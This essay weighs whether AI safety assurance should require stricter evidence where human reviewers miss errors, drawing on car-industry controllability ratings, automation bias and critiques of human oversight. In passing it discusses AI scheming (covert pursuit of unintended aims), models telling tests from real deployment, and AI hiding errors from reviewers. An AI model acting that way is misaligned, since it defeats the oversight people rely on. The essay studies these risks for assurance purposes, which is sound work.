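# Should AI Safety Assurance Be Stricter Where Human Reviewers Are Unlikely to Catch Errors?

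## What assurance is and why catching errors matters to it

Safety assurance is the work of showing, with evidence and argument, that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers have long done this for aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and medical devices, and AI developers have begun to do the same. How much evidence engineers ask for depends mostly on how bad a failure would be and, in some industries, also on whether people could step in. For example, car engineers accept less evidence that a fault will not occur if a driver can feel it and brake in time.

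People who work on AI safety disagree about whether AI should get the same allowance. People do review much of AI's output before it takes effect. Programmers read generated code, for example, and doctors read suggested diagnoses. If these reviewers catch nearly every mistake, a developer can reasonably do less to prove that the model makes few. By the same reasoning, the AI systems whose reviewers miss the most mistakes need the strongest evidence.

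### The basic terms

A gas boiler in a rented flat can illustrate most of the vocabulary.

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written for the US Defense Department, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) define *assurance* as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will do its job without unacceptable risk. They grant that nobody can show a complex system to be free of all risk, so somebody has to decide how much risk and doubt to tolerate. For the boiler, assurance is the engineer's service record with its readings of the exhaust gases, which gives stronger grounds for confidence than ten years without an accident.

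*Assurance rigor* is how demanding the evidence for a system's safety must be: how deep the testing goes, how independent the reviewers are, and how much statistical confidence the results give. A tenant can check a radiator by touching it, but checking a boiler takes a qualified engineer with a meter. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) draw on long experience with safety-critical software to distinguish how safe a system is, for instance a chance of failure below one in a billion per hour, from how sure the assessor is of that figure. An assessor with 95% confidence expects to be wrong one time in twenty. The requirements for both differ by orders of magnitude between everyday and critical systems, and Bloomfield and Rushby insist that engineers cannot close the gap by trying harder at the same methods. AI has no settled scale of rigor yet. *Frontier AI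 Auditing* (2026) proposes one, a set of "AI Assurance Levels" that a sceptical outsider could use to judge how far to rely on an auditor's conclusions.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A landlord makes a small one by arguing that the boiler burns cleanly, the flue carries the exhaust outdoors and the alarm works, and supporting each claim with a measurement. Google DeepMind published a much larger one in 2025, arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by "scheming", which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

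Three further terms describe the danger itself. *Severity* is how bad the harm would be. Carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler can kill, while a broken thermostat leaves a room cold. *Exposure* is how often people or systems are in a position to be harmed, so it is higher for a boiler that runs all winter in an occupied flat than for one in a cabin that the owner visits twice a year. *Controllability* is the chance that people or systems downstream detect an error and correct it before it does harm. Gas suppliers add a strong smell to natural gas so that people notice a leak, open the windows and leave. Both gases can kill, but carbon monoxide has no smell, so people can't detect it unaided.

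Engineers combine these factors into an overall rating, *criticality*, which they use to set the rigor of assurance. A boiler next to a bedroom with no alarm would rate high. The car industry combines severity, exposure and controllability into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, though it defines controllability more narrowly, in terms of drivers and other people involved.

Six outside reviewers applied the same three factors to Google DeepMind's safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They rated severity at the highest level. Exposure was harder to judge because "internal deployment" could mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has some 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. They called exposure substantial on either reading. They would not assume that controllability was high, since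 scheming is covert by definition and human overseers tire and defer to machines. These ratings pointed to high criticality, and the reviewers judged the safety case less rigorous than a comparable rating would require in cars or aviation.

Some methods build the rating differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) presents a risk assessment of the whole system as the way to determine its criticality and tolerable risk. Kapusta and colleagues take their definition of risk from a US military standard, which combines severity with probability and has no separate term for controllability, so human correction counts only if it makes the harm less probable. Srivastava (2026) goes further in *R-BED*, a proposed and so far untested method for deciding whether to authorize an AI system. It forbids any safeguard from lowering the basic classification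 of how serious the consequences are, although a safeguard backed by evidence can reduce the estimate of the remaining risk.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use the risk rating in the opposite direction, to decide how closely people should supervise, with active involvement in decisions at medium or high risk and looser monitoring at low risk. Combining this approach with a controllability factor requires some care, because a high rating could lead to adding a reviewer whose presence then lowers the rating. The system could then face a lighter burden of proof even though nobody has tested the reviewer.

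### From an error to its correction

An error is not yet a harm. Suppose an AI agent prepares a company's payments to its suppliers and enters 4,000 dollars where the invoice asks for 400. For a person to prevent the loss, four things have to happen:

1. The error is visible. The amount appears on the approval screen and is not buried in a batch total.
2. Someone looks. The clerk reads the line before approving it.
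3. They recognize it as an error. The clerk knows, or checks, what the invoice asked for.
4. They can correct it before harm occurs. The clerk has the authority to stop the payment and does so before the money leaves.

The company corrects an error only if all four steps succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones did, the company corrects about 66% of errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). To correct 90%, it would need each step to succeed more than 97% of the time. Improving one step also helps less when another is weak. If clerks read only half the payments, training them to spot wrong amounts can't raise the share of errors corrected above half.

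Srivastava gives a shorter version of the same chain, in which *d* is the probability that someone detects a failure, *t* that they then intervene in time, and *c* that the intervention contains it. The remaining share of harm is 1 − *d·t·c*. If *t* is zero, monitoring prevents no harm even when detection is perfect.

Chemical engineers take a similar view of alarms. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from the British safety regulator HSE, treats the sensor, the alarm signal, the operator's response and the equipment that carries out the response as parts of one safety function. Better hardware can improve such a function only to a limited extent because, according to *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, its chance of failure depends mainly on whether the operator detects, diagnoses and responds correctly within the time allowed.

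### Time to detection and time to harm

How quickly a safeguard must respond depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. In *Impacts of Process Safety Time on Layer of Protection Analysis*, Barnard and Creel (2015) say that a safeguard in a chemical plant counts only if it responds quickly enough to stop the particular accident it exists to prevent. Process safety time is roughly the interval between the start of a dangerous deviation and the accident. They add that engineers often postpone or overlook the estimate needed to check this condition.

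For AI, the comparison is between the time people need to detect and correct an error and the time the error takes to do damage. A wrong figure in a draft report may do no harm for a week. But on August 1, 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The reviewers in *Lessons from External Review* cite this as a case of severe harm under ordinary oversight. Anyone who checked the firm's positions that evening would have found the problem easily, but only after the losses had occurred.

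Some harms leave no time for correction once they have begun. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of secret information, which nobody can take back once it is lost. In such cases, only a check before the action helps. A required approval holds the action until the reviewer decides, whereas a person monitoring a running system has to notice the problem and step in before the harm occurs. Approval also causes delay, and Kandikatla and Radeljić point out that in a medical emergency this can hinder a decision. When the time needed for detection is unknown, Srivastava's rule is to assume the worst.

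### How many errors get through

The arithmetic is short:

harmful errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − share caught and corrected in time)

At an error rate of 1%, 10,000 outputs contain 100 errors. If reviewers catch and correct 90% of them, 10 get through, but if they catch 45%, 55 get through. Halving the share caught multiplies the harm by five and a half, because harm depends on the share missed, which rises from 10% to 55%. To keep uncaught errors at 10 with the weaker reviewers, the developer would have to reduce the error rate to about 0.18%.

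A lower error rate also takes more evidence to establish. If a system passes all *n* tests, a standard formula that Srivastava uses gives an upper limit on its true error rate. The last column below applies that formula at 95% confidence.

| Share caught and corrected in time | Errors that get through at a 1% error rate | Error rate that keeps the total at 10 | Tests without a single error needed to show that rate |
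|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 10% | 29 |
| 90% | 10 | 1% | 299 |
| 45% | 55 | 0.18% | about 1,650 |
| 0% | 100 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

A developer who can count on human reviewers to correct 99% of errors needs about a hundredth of the testing of one who can count on them to correct none. But a developer who assumes they correct 90% when they really correct 45% will test too little, and nothing in the test results will reveal the mistake.

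The formula treats every uncorrected error as equally harmful and uses an average. Srivastava notes that if people mostly catch the harmless failures, this kind of calculation understates the remaining harm. The share of errors caught and corrected is also smaller than the *detection rate*, the share a reviewer notices, because reviewers don't correct every error they notice. The test counts assume that the tests resemble real use. That assumption has become harder to defend because models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report*.

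### Automation bias

The figure for human correction is harder to trust because people don't judge a machine's output as independently as they judge other things. This tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions is called *automation bias*. The term comes from aviation research. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, applied it to new kinds of human error that can occur when automation takes over tasks such as monitoring a flight. People make an error of *commission* when they follow wrong advice without checking it, or even despite contrary evidence in front of them, as when a writer accepts a spellchecker's wrong correction. They make an error of *omission* when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a writer sends a letter with "form" for "from" because the spellchecker did not underline it.

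Either kind can prevent correction even when a reviewer is in place and has the authority to intervene. The reviewer may not look hard at what the machine passed over, or may look and defer to the machine. Experience is not an obvious remedy, since the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports a closely related complacency in experts as well as novices.

### Four views

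A *controllability credit* is a reduction in the rigor required of a developer because people are expected to catch errors. There are four main views of it. The full-credit view is that AI should follow the car industry's example and require less evidence when human correction is more likely to succeed. The no-credit view is that human review should count for nothing until somebody has shown that it works, for instance with a *planted-error test*, which inserts known errors into reviewers' ordinary work and counts how many they catch and correct. The limited-credit view is that human correction should reduce the required rigor somewhat, but never below a minimum that depends on severity. The fourth view is that developers should rely mainly on software that blocks unsafe outputs whatever the reviewer does, such as the simple, thoroughly verified "guards" that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend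 where checking a result is easier than producing it.

People who share the same values can still disagree here, because much of the dispute is over facts. These include how often reviewers notice an AI's errors, whether they notice dangerous errors as often as trivial ones, and whether they can keep up as the volume of output grows. It is also disputed whether a success rate measured in a trial holds up after months of daily work with a system that is nearly always right. If reviewers steadily caught 90% of errors in real use, it would be hard to oppose giving human review full credit, but a rate that varied between 90% and 45% with workload would be a reason to cap that credit or measure the rate again in each setting. The case for automatic checks depends on how many of the serious errors a machine can recognize at all. All of these estimates may be wrong together if the AI can hide its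 errors from the people or software looking for them.

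## The case for lighter assurance where people can step in

The car industry offers a working example of the full-credit view. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, lets manufacturers do less to rule out a fault that drivers can handle. The industry has nearly 20 years' experience with the standard. *Evolution of Functional Safety* (Ward, 2024) describes its principles as widely accepted, although engineers still differ in how they apply them.

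People who want the same rule for AI argue that strict evidence is expensive, so developers should spend the most on it where nothing else would stop an error from causing harm. A programmer sees at once when a coding assistant puts a button in the wrong place on a web page, but if an agent deletes customer records overnight, nobody is there to catch the mistake before the records are gone.

### How car engineers rate a hazard

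Part 3 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) describes the method. Engineers consider a fault in a particular driving situation, such as a steering motor jamming on a motorway, and assign it a class for each of three factors.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | So unlikely that engineers can disregard it | Controllable in general |
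| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | At least 99% of drivers or others involved can usually avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability, under 1% of driving time | At least 90% can usually avoid harm |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | Medium probability, 1% to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% can usually avoid harm |
| 4 | – | High probability, over 10% of driving time | – |

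A zero in any column means that the hazard needs no ASIL. For every other combination, engineers look up the rating. These are the ratings at the highest severity, S3, where QM means that the manufacturer's ordinary quality management is enough:

| Controllability | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 (at least 99% avoid harm) | QM | QM | A | B |
| C2 (at least 90%) | QM | A | B | C |
| C3 (fewer than 90%) | A | B | C | D |

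Each step down in severity lowers every entry by one level, until it reaches QM. A change of one controllability class therefore affects the rating exactly as much as a change of one severity class. In an everyday driving situation, a fault that could kill but that 99% of drivers can handle gets the same rating, B, as a fault that causes only light or moderate injuries but that more than a tenth of drivers can't handle.

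In a car with an electric motor inside each wheel, a failed motor drags or pushes one side of the car and makes it veer. On a fast road this could kill someone (S3), and people spend more than a tenth of their driving time on such roads (E4). If the pull is gentle enough that at least 99% of drivers can hold their lane, the hazard is C1 and the rating is B. If the pull is stronger and only 95% can, the hazard is C2 and the rating is C. If fewer than 90% can, the hazard is C3 and the rating is D. The manufacturer can lower the rating from D to B by limiting the force a failed motor can apply, provided the limit itself is dependable.

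Engineers use this reasoning in practice. Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) analyzed steering and braking systems for the US transport department in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*. They rated unintended sideways movement at D when the steering caused it but at B when the brakes did, because a driver can still steer the car back on course when the brakes malfunction.

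### What a higher rating requires

The rating determines how much work the manufacturer must do and who must check it. The table below lists some differences between ratings. The software column shows what the standard "highly recommends", its strongest form of recommendation. The hourly failure targets are approximate and come from *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020).

| ASIL | Software tests should exercise | Dangerous hardware failures per hour | Who assesses the safety work as a whole |
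|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every statement in the code | 1 in 1 million | No requirement |
| B | Every statement and every branch | 1 in 10 million | Preferably someone other than the developers |
| C | Every branch | 1 in 10 million | Someone from a different team |
| D | Every branch, and each condition's separate effect on a decision | 1 in 100 million | Someone from a different department or company |

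The hardware must also detect or neutralize 90% of its own dangerous single faults at B, 97% at C and 99% at D.

A lower rating need not mean more harm. Suppose a D-rated part fails once in 100 million hours and no driver can cope with the failure, so harm also occurs once in 100 million hours. A C-rated part may fail ten times as often, but at C2 at most a tenth of drivers come to harm when it fails, so harm occurs no more often. A B-rated part may fail as often as the C-rated one, but at C1 at most one driver in a hundred comes to harm, so harm is at least ten times rarer than with the D-rated part.

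The calculation depends on engineers assigning the right controllability class. If only half of drivers can handle a fault rated C1, harm occurs 50 times as often as the engineers planned for. The calculation also covers only random hardware failures. Lohn calls such figures a rough guide and notes that some safety standards do not apply failure probabilities to software at all.

### The argument for AI

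Suppose a hospital uses two AI tools that each make 100 harmful errors a year. Staff correct 90 of the first tool's errors and none of the second's. An engineering team has time to halve the error rate of only one tool. Improving the first would prevent 5 cases of harm a year, while improving the second would prevent 50. A rule that required equal evidence for both tools would divert effort from the second, where it would prevent ten times as much harm.

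The case becomes stronger when developers can't get the required evidence. A manufacturer relying on test driving alone would need about 300 million hours without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a part fails less than once in 100 million hours. Car engineers instead calculate the part's failure rate from the known failure rates of its components. AI developers can't do the same, because a neural network has no components with known failure rates.

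According to Lohn, a system that classifies ten images a second would need an accuracy of about 99.999997% to fail less than once in a thousand hours, the weakest numerical target in aviation. In 2020 the best image classifiers still got more than one image in a hundred wrong, an error rate more than 300,000 times too high. Models have improved since then. If human correction didn't count, many useful systems could never qualify for serious work. Lohn points out that driver-assistance systems with low ratings are acceptable because the driver can take over.

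Giving credit for high controllability also encourages companies to make errors easy to see and undo. For instance, a company might have its coding agent show each change next to the old version and keep a copy that restores it. Companies would lose part of that incentive if they had to supply the same evidence however controllable their systems were.

How much money the rule saves is less clear. In *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, Van Eikema Hommes (2016) reports that some in the car industry argue that cautious ratings make vehicles more expensive. Others reply that mass production spreads the cost over many cars, and that designing for safety from the start may cost nothing extra. AI developers can also spread costs over many users, but they replace their models every few months and have to gather much of the evidence again each time.

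### Similar factors in other industries

Machinery engineers use a factor similar to controllability. ISO 13849-1 covers the safety-related parts of control systems, such as the circuit that stops a press when someone opens its guard. It sets a required performance level from *a* (lowest) to *e* (highest) based on how severe the injury could be, how often or how long people are exposed, and how possible it is to avoid the hazard. The third factor has only two values: people can avoid the harm under certain conditions, or hardly at all. If a press can crush a hand and workers reach into it all day, the required level is *e* when they can't pull back in time and *d* when they can. Being able to avoid the harm lowers the required level by at most one, whereas in cars moving from C3 to C1 can lower it by two.

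Failure mode and effects analysis is a method for listing the ways a product can fail. In its traditional form, engineers score each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. A failure with severity 9 and likelihood 3 scores 54 if existing checks are good at finding it (detection 2), but 216 if they are poor (detection 8), which moves it up the list for redesign. These checks are usually the manufacturer's own tests before the product goes on sale, so a low detection score is weak evidence that a user would notice the failure later. Brewer and colleagues left detection scores out of their analysis because they were studying an early concept and had no data to base them on.

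The US military standard MIL-STD-882E rates software by how severe a failure could be and how much control the software has, so a program that acts alone can need more scrutiny than one that leaves room for intervention. Van Eikema Hommes advises caution with this approach because pilots have had accidents after losing track of what a partly automatic system was doing. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets the level of scrutiny by severity alone.

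### The evidence behind the controllability rating

In *Agonising over ASILs*, Ellims and Monkhouse, two engineers who worked on motors inside car wheels, call controllability "the critical factor" in the rating. They argue that severity and exposure are largely fixed in any given situation, so controllability is the only factor a developer can do much about. But they found the standard unclear on what evidence should support the choice of class.

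That combination is risky because a developer can earn a lower rating by making a fault easier to handle, but it is cheaper to argue that drivers would cope with the existing design. Van Eikema Hommes's earlier *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard* (2012) noted that differences in ratings between companies affect their development costs and legal liability, which gives them a commercial interest in how faults are rated.

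Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* points out that the percentages are guidance, not binding definitions, and that the wording doesn't specify which drivers count towards the 90% or how often "usually" is. Which drivers count matters a great deal if young and elderly drivers respond differently to the same fault.

In one of Van Eikema Hommes's examples, a driver leaves a highway on a tight curve with adaptive cruise control on. The radar may stop detecting the car ahead, and the two cars may collide. The severity is S3 and the exposure is E2, and the standard's examples rate the controllability of losing a driver-assistance system as C0 or C1. The result is QM (quality management), so a potentially fatal collision falls outside the safety standard's requirements. Van Eikema Hommes found no clear evidence for the favorable controllability class and suggests using severity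 alone when valid data are missing.

Ellims and Monkhouse also criticize the other factors. Almost any crash at speed could be rated S3, but across all recorded accidents the most serious injuries are too rare to justify that class. Engineers can also divide a driving situation into ever narrower cases until each looks rare enough for a lower rating, which Ellims and Monkhouse call "salami slicing". The standard also has no category for partial control, as when a driver brakes too late to avoid a crash but early enough to make it less severe.

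The standard partly guards against these problems. Engineers must give a reason for each controllability rating, and someone from a separate department or company must review the hazard analysis. The final rating must also reflect the worst driving situation, so the cruise-control hazard might end up well above QM once engineers consider other situations. SAE International's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018) adds a method and sample results for steering, braking and other systems that control a car's motion. These measures make it harder to pick a convenient scenario, but they do less to correct a mistaken belief about drivers that affects every scenario in the same way, which only tests with drivers can correct.

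Ellims and Monkhouse's own tests show that such evidence can favor the full-credit view. They deliberately made the wheel motors in a test car fail and measured how quickly the driver corrected the steering. Over 89 runs, the reaction times were generally within half a second, which is fast enough for a reflex. Earlier studies of steering faults and simulated gusts of wind had found similarly quick responses. The results also gave a usable design limit, which was the motor force at which the car turned about as sharply as those studies had found drivers could tolerate. These 89 runs in one car can't establish that 99% of all drivers would cope, but they are much better evidence than a guess.

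The same results suggest why AI is a harder case. A driver feels the car pull to one side and has corrected small drifts thousands of times. Ellims and Monkhouse expect much less of people when a fault calls for thought or an unfamiliar action. Measured braking reactions range from about a third of a second to more than four seconds, and many drivers in emergencies don't brake at all. Someone reviewing AI output usually has more time than a driver, but a wrong number in a financial report looks no different from a right one. The reviewer has to work out that something is wrong, so drivers' success with reflexes is weak evidence about how well people review AI output.

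### What happens when the driver stops paying attention

Brewer and colleagues tested the standard's logic on a lane-centering system, which steers continuously to keep a car in its lane. They rated five hazards at different levels of driving automation. At Level 1 the system helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4 the car needs no driver in some conditions, and at Level 5 it needs no driver in any conditions.

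| Hazard | Level 1 | Level 2, driver engaged | Level 2, driver not engaged | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers too little and leaves the lane | B | B | D | D |
| Steers too much and leaves the lane | D | D | D | D |
| Switches off without warning | B | B | D | D |
| Hands over control badly | B | B | D | D, if a person can take over |
| Interferes with other vehicle systems | B | B | D | D |

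The two Level 2 columns describe cars that do the same share of the driving, but only the first car's design keeps the driver engaged. For the second, the analysts allowed for a driver who is distracted or can't take over at once, which raises four of the five ratings from B to D. A D rating is possible only at S3, E4 and C3. If the same driving situation set both ratings, the B must have come from C1, and the estimated share of drivers who can avoid harm has fallen from at least 99% to under 90%. The analysts assumed C3, the worst class, for disengaged drivers without measuring this fall. They also assumed it for Levels 3 to 5, partly because some cars at the highest levels may have no steering wheel.

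In simulator studies, less than an hour of automated driving slowed drivers' braking responses by 0.8 to 1.5 seconds. At 120 kilometers per hour, a car travels another 27 to 50 meters in that time. Other research estimated that drivers need around 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. Disengaged drivers may also not know which functions are still working or realize that the automation has been compensating for a slippery surface.

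The remaining hazard, steering too much, is rated D even with an attentive driver. The analysts set no limit on how hard the system could turn the wheel, so they could not count on the driver to overcome it. Lighter assurance in this scheme therefore requires both an attentive driver and a fault the driver can handle.

A higher rating can change the design of the whole car. A faulty lane-centering system can switch itself off and hand back the steering if the driver is paying attention. But if the driver may be looking at a phone, the system has to keep steering after the first fault, at least long enough for the driver to take over. That may require duplicate sensors, computers and power supplies, as well as a backup for the steering system itself.

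Manufacturers would rather keep the driver engaged. The full lane-centering study, published by the US road safety agency NHTSA, assumes that Level 1 and 2 systems switch off when sensors show that the driver is no longer engaged, and cites one that may do so within five seconds. Similarly, railways have for decades used a cab device that stops the train if the engineer does not respond to a prompt, typically within 30 seconds. Brewer and colleagues report that these devices have greatly reduced accidents caused by sleeping engineers, though some engineers learn to press the button while dozing. They conclude that a system for enforcing drivers' attention would need its own safety assessment.

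All these ratings concern electronic malfunctions, so for now AI developers can use the car industry's reasoning but not its numbers. The NHTSA study leaves out cases in which working sensors misread the road. Those cases are closer to the usual errors of an AI model, which can give a wrong answer while every part of it works as designed. According to UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the next edition of the standard, expected in 2027, needs to include updates on AI.

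That reasoning is stricter than the phrase "full credit" suggests. A clerk who approves an AI agent's payments without reading them is much like a Level 2 driver who has stopped watching the road. If a company can foresee that many clerks won't read every line, the car industry's method would not let it rate the agent only on the assumption that they do. The company would also have to rate the agent for inattentive clerks, and it would have to meet the higher of the two standards unless it had a reliable way to keep clerks reading.

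## The case for giving human oversight no credit until it is shown to work

Even under the car industry's method, the company's own managers would estimate how attentive its clerks are. On the no-credit view, the managers would have to rate the payment agent as if nobody checked its work, until a test had shown how many wrong payments the clerks stop.

Giving human oversight no credit until it is shown to work is hard on a company whose reviewers really are careful. Sceptics accept this because they expect untested estimates of how often reviewers correct errors to be too high, and because a company that has overestimated its reviewers may not find out until something serious goes wrong.

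### A harder job with less practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) made the sceptics' oldest argument in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about the operators of automated industrial plants. Engineers automate whatever they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch a machine that nearly always works and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation because something has already gone wrong, yet the operator now gets almost no practice.

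Bainbridge argued that after a long spell of watching, an experienced operator may perform like a novice, overshooting and having to correct instead of bringing the process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to respond to a sudden alarm has no such time. Earlier studies had found that even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

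Practice would not remove every difficulty. A company often automates a decision because a computer makes it faster or better than a person, and then asks a person to check it. The operator can't repeat the calculation in time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". A lawyer who approves an AI's summary of 10,000 contracts is in much the same position, because the lawyer doesn't have time to read them.

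The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which Elish (2019) recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones*, fits Bainbridge's description closely. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the automatic system handed control to the crew. One pilot pulled the nose up, and when the plane began to stall he kept pulling, although the standard remedy was to push the nose down. The plane hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, whose pilots monitor more than they fly. Loss of skill was probably not the only cause, since alarms sounded constantly and neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

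Bainbridge still saw a role for plant operators. Her paper recommends letting them run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that is impractical, along with alarms for rare events and automatic systems whose failures are obvious. She argues that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) is more positive about operators, describing the variability of human performance as an indispensable asset without which few of the usual safety measures would work.

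These replies show that people can be useful in the system, which few sceptics deny. They don't show how often a particular group of reviewers catches a particular kind of error. Some of Bainbridge's evidence also applies only loosely to AI. The half-hour limit matters for someone monitoring an agent's activity live, but less for an editor who can spend an afternoon on one draft. Loss of practice is a more general worry, since a programmer who only approves code may eventually get worse at judging it.

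### Credit for a driver who is no longer there

Credit for human oversight can be correct when engineers grant it and wrong a few years later. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) considers a company that fits self-driving equipment to an ordinary car. The car's original engineers rated its parts on the assumption that a competent driver would cope with some failures, for example by pressing harder if the brakes lose their power assistance, or by slowing to a stop in whatever light there is if the headlights fail at night. Parts that needed less evidence for this reason keep their lower rating after the self-driving equipment replaces the driver.

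The company that makes the self-driving equipment may never have seen the original analysis, so it can't tell which failures its software has to handle. Koopman, Kane and Black say the company should obtain or reconstruct every assumption that analysis made about the driver, then either show that the software can do what the driver did or make a different safety argument. If it can't recover the assumptions, it should analyze how each part might fail. It should also plan for defects that drivers of similar cars have reported, such as uncommanded acceleration.

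AI products change in the same way, and faster. Suppose a company only lightly tests a coding assistant because a programmer reads each suggestion before accepting it. A year later, the company lets the same model work overnight and merge its own changes. If the company hasn't updated its safety case, it is still giving credit for a review that no longer happens.

A supporter of full credit can answer that this is a reason to keep better records, not to start from zero. The company could record who the reviewer is, what they see and how long they have for each item, and rate the system again when any of these changes. That would deal with the overnight agent. It is less likely to catch a programmer whose load gradually rises from 20 changes a day to 200, because no single day's increase would prompt anyone to reopen the safety case. A fixed expiry date for the credit would help in both cases.

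### Oversight that makes a weak tool acceptable

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stressed human discretion and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement. None required an agency to test how well people and the algorithm worked together before using the algorithm.

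Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks most of the evidence is against human oversight policies. London police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often disagreed with algorithms that assess defendants' risk, but mainly to detain people the algorithms had recommended for release.

The judges' behavior suggests that even zero credit may be too generous. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs, 100 of them with errors. Reviewers correct 60 of the errors but also overturn 1% of the 9,900 correct outputs, which adds 99 new errors. The total rises from 100 to 139, so the company would have done better without the reviewers, even though a 60% detection rate would seem to justify a modest credit.

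Green also objects that a promise of human oversight persuades people to accept tools they would otherwise reject. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias but allowed judges to consult the program as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular because if the score can't change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the court needed some evidence that judges can tell good scores from bad ones.

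Green therefore wants governments to assume that oversight is ineffective "unless proven otherwise". An agency would first run experiments with ordinary people to find obvious problems, then with the officials who would use the tool, and would keep monitoring those officials after adopting it. This is the no-credit view, except that Green would also forbid some uses of algorithms however well oversight worked.

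The evidence is more mixed than this conclusion suggests. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. Much of the research also concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which a judge can't look up the way a clerk can look up an invoice. Results from courtrooms may therefore understate how well reviewers perform when they have something to check the AI against. The evidence supports testing each use separately, as Green also recommends, more strongly than it supports expecting most of those tests to go badly.

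### Blame for the nearest person

Elish's term *moral crumple zone* describes a person who takes the blame for an automated system they could barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator in Elish's cases absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. Operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them into switching off pumps the reactor needed. Newspapers blamed human error. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognize her, and its self-driving mode had switched off the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably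 not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

Blaming the safety driver for an accident doesn't change how many errors safety drivers catch, but it can change what the company learns. If investigators record a crash as the driver's failure, the company may replace the driver and leave the software and its safety rating unchanged. Aviation rules can have a similar effect. Elish reports that certification standards count an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Certification doesn't cover whether the pilot can take over in that time.

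Somebody has to answer for the result, and Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines can't be. Reviewers who expect consequences also have a reason to look carefully. But the operators at Three Mile Island couldn't tell how much water was in the reactor, and fear of punishment would not have changed that.

Elish's argument is based on a few famous accidents and concerns public perceptions more than engineering decisions, so it can't show how often misplaced blame leads to a wrong safety rating. Elish also describes a case in which the manufacturer was blamed instead of the operators. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and its operators had no way of seeing the fault.

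### The developer who benefits makes the estimate

AI developers have the same interest in favorable ratings as car companies, and that interest can affect the ratings even when developers are honest. If the available studies put the share of errors caught between 85% and 95%, a developer under time pressure can choose 92% in good faith. On the car industry's scale, any figure above 90% leads to a better class.

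Green describes how sellers of algorithms benefit from claiming both that an algorithm is precise and that it only advises human staff. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then described it as merely a "second opinion" when critics objected. Both claims could be true, but each weakens the other. People who hear that the algorithm is precise have less reason to question it.

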